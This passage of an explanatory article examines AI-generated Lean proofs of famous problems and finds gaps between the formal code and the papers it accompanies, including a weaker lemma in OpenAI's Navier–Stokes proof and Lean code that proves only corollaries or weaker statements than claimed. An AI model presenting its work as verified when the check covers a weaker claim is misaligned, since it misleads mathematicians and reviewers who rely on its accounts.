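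Lean proofs of this length are becoming less unusual. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is nearly as long, and de Moura mentions a Lean project on the Courtade–Kumar theorem with more than 50 million lines. But people already understood a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so the Lean version was needed only to confirm it, whereas the Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis is the only complete account of the argument. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that Terence Tao argued in October, before Alpöge's release, that optimising for solved problems alone is "now actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics". On this view, most of the work remains to be done when a proof is correct but nobody learns anything from it.

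### Navier–Stokes: a Lean proof that differs from the paper

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September 2026 as a 166-page paper and a Lean version. Members of the Lean community ran the Lean version through checkers they had built themselves, and it passed, as de Moura says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*.

A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then compared the paper and Lean versions. Their study, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (6 October 2026), found that the two versions do not match. The clearest example is Lemma 8.6, which bounds the derivatives of one function using those of another. The Lean version requires control of one more derivative than the paper version to reach the same conclusion.

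The difference resembles that between two bounds for a periodic function f whose average is zero:

max |f| ≤ C · max |f′| and max |f| ≤ D · max |f″|,

where C and D are constants. The second follows from the first, but it is no help to someone who knows only how large f′ can be. In the same way, the Lean version of the lemma is weaker than the one in the paper. The kernel has confirmed that the weaker lemma is enough for the Lean proof. It has not confirmed the paper's lemma, or that the rest of the paper would still work with the weaker one.

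*OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. This is plausible, but it would mean that the code does not verify the paper's proof, which was the main reason to present the two together. OpenAI had described the Lean code as formalising "the results presented in" the paper. Read strictly, that phrase covers the theorems and not the arguments, but a reader would naturally take the code as support for the paper's reasoning. *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* (Deutschlandfunk Nova) reports that Hansen's team needed two weeks of detailed checking to find the mismatch.

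A formal proof certifies only the statement in its code, not the claims in the accompanying paper. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, and Buzzard counts 290 results with Lean code in his post. For about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. Buzzard notes that OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Three of the manuscripts without Lean code were later found to contain a sign error and have been retracted.

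Even a faithful statement can leave open the question people wanted answered. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result allows an outside force to act on the fluid. The official wording of the prize problem permits this, but many mathematicians care more about the case without a force. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* calls the permission a controversial loophole. Peter Woit similarly criticizes OpenAI's later result on Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he argues that the Lean code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official description of that prize problem explicitly excludes.

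Alpöge's release has largely avoided these problems, because the statement comes from Mathlib and there is hardly any prose that could disagree with the code. The problems will return when someone writes the first readable account of the proof. People used AI agents to write explanations of the Yang–Mills code within hours of its release. Such an explanation may misdescribe the Lean argument, and the kernel will not catch the mistake because it checks only the code. Someone will have to compare the explanation with the code, as Hansen's team did, or formalise the explanation separately.
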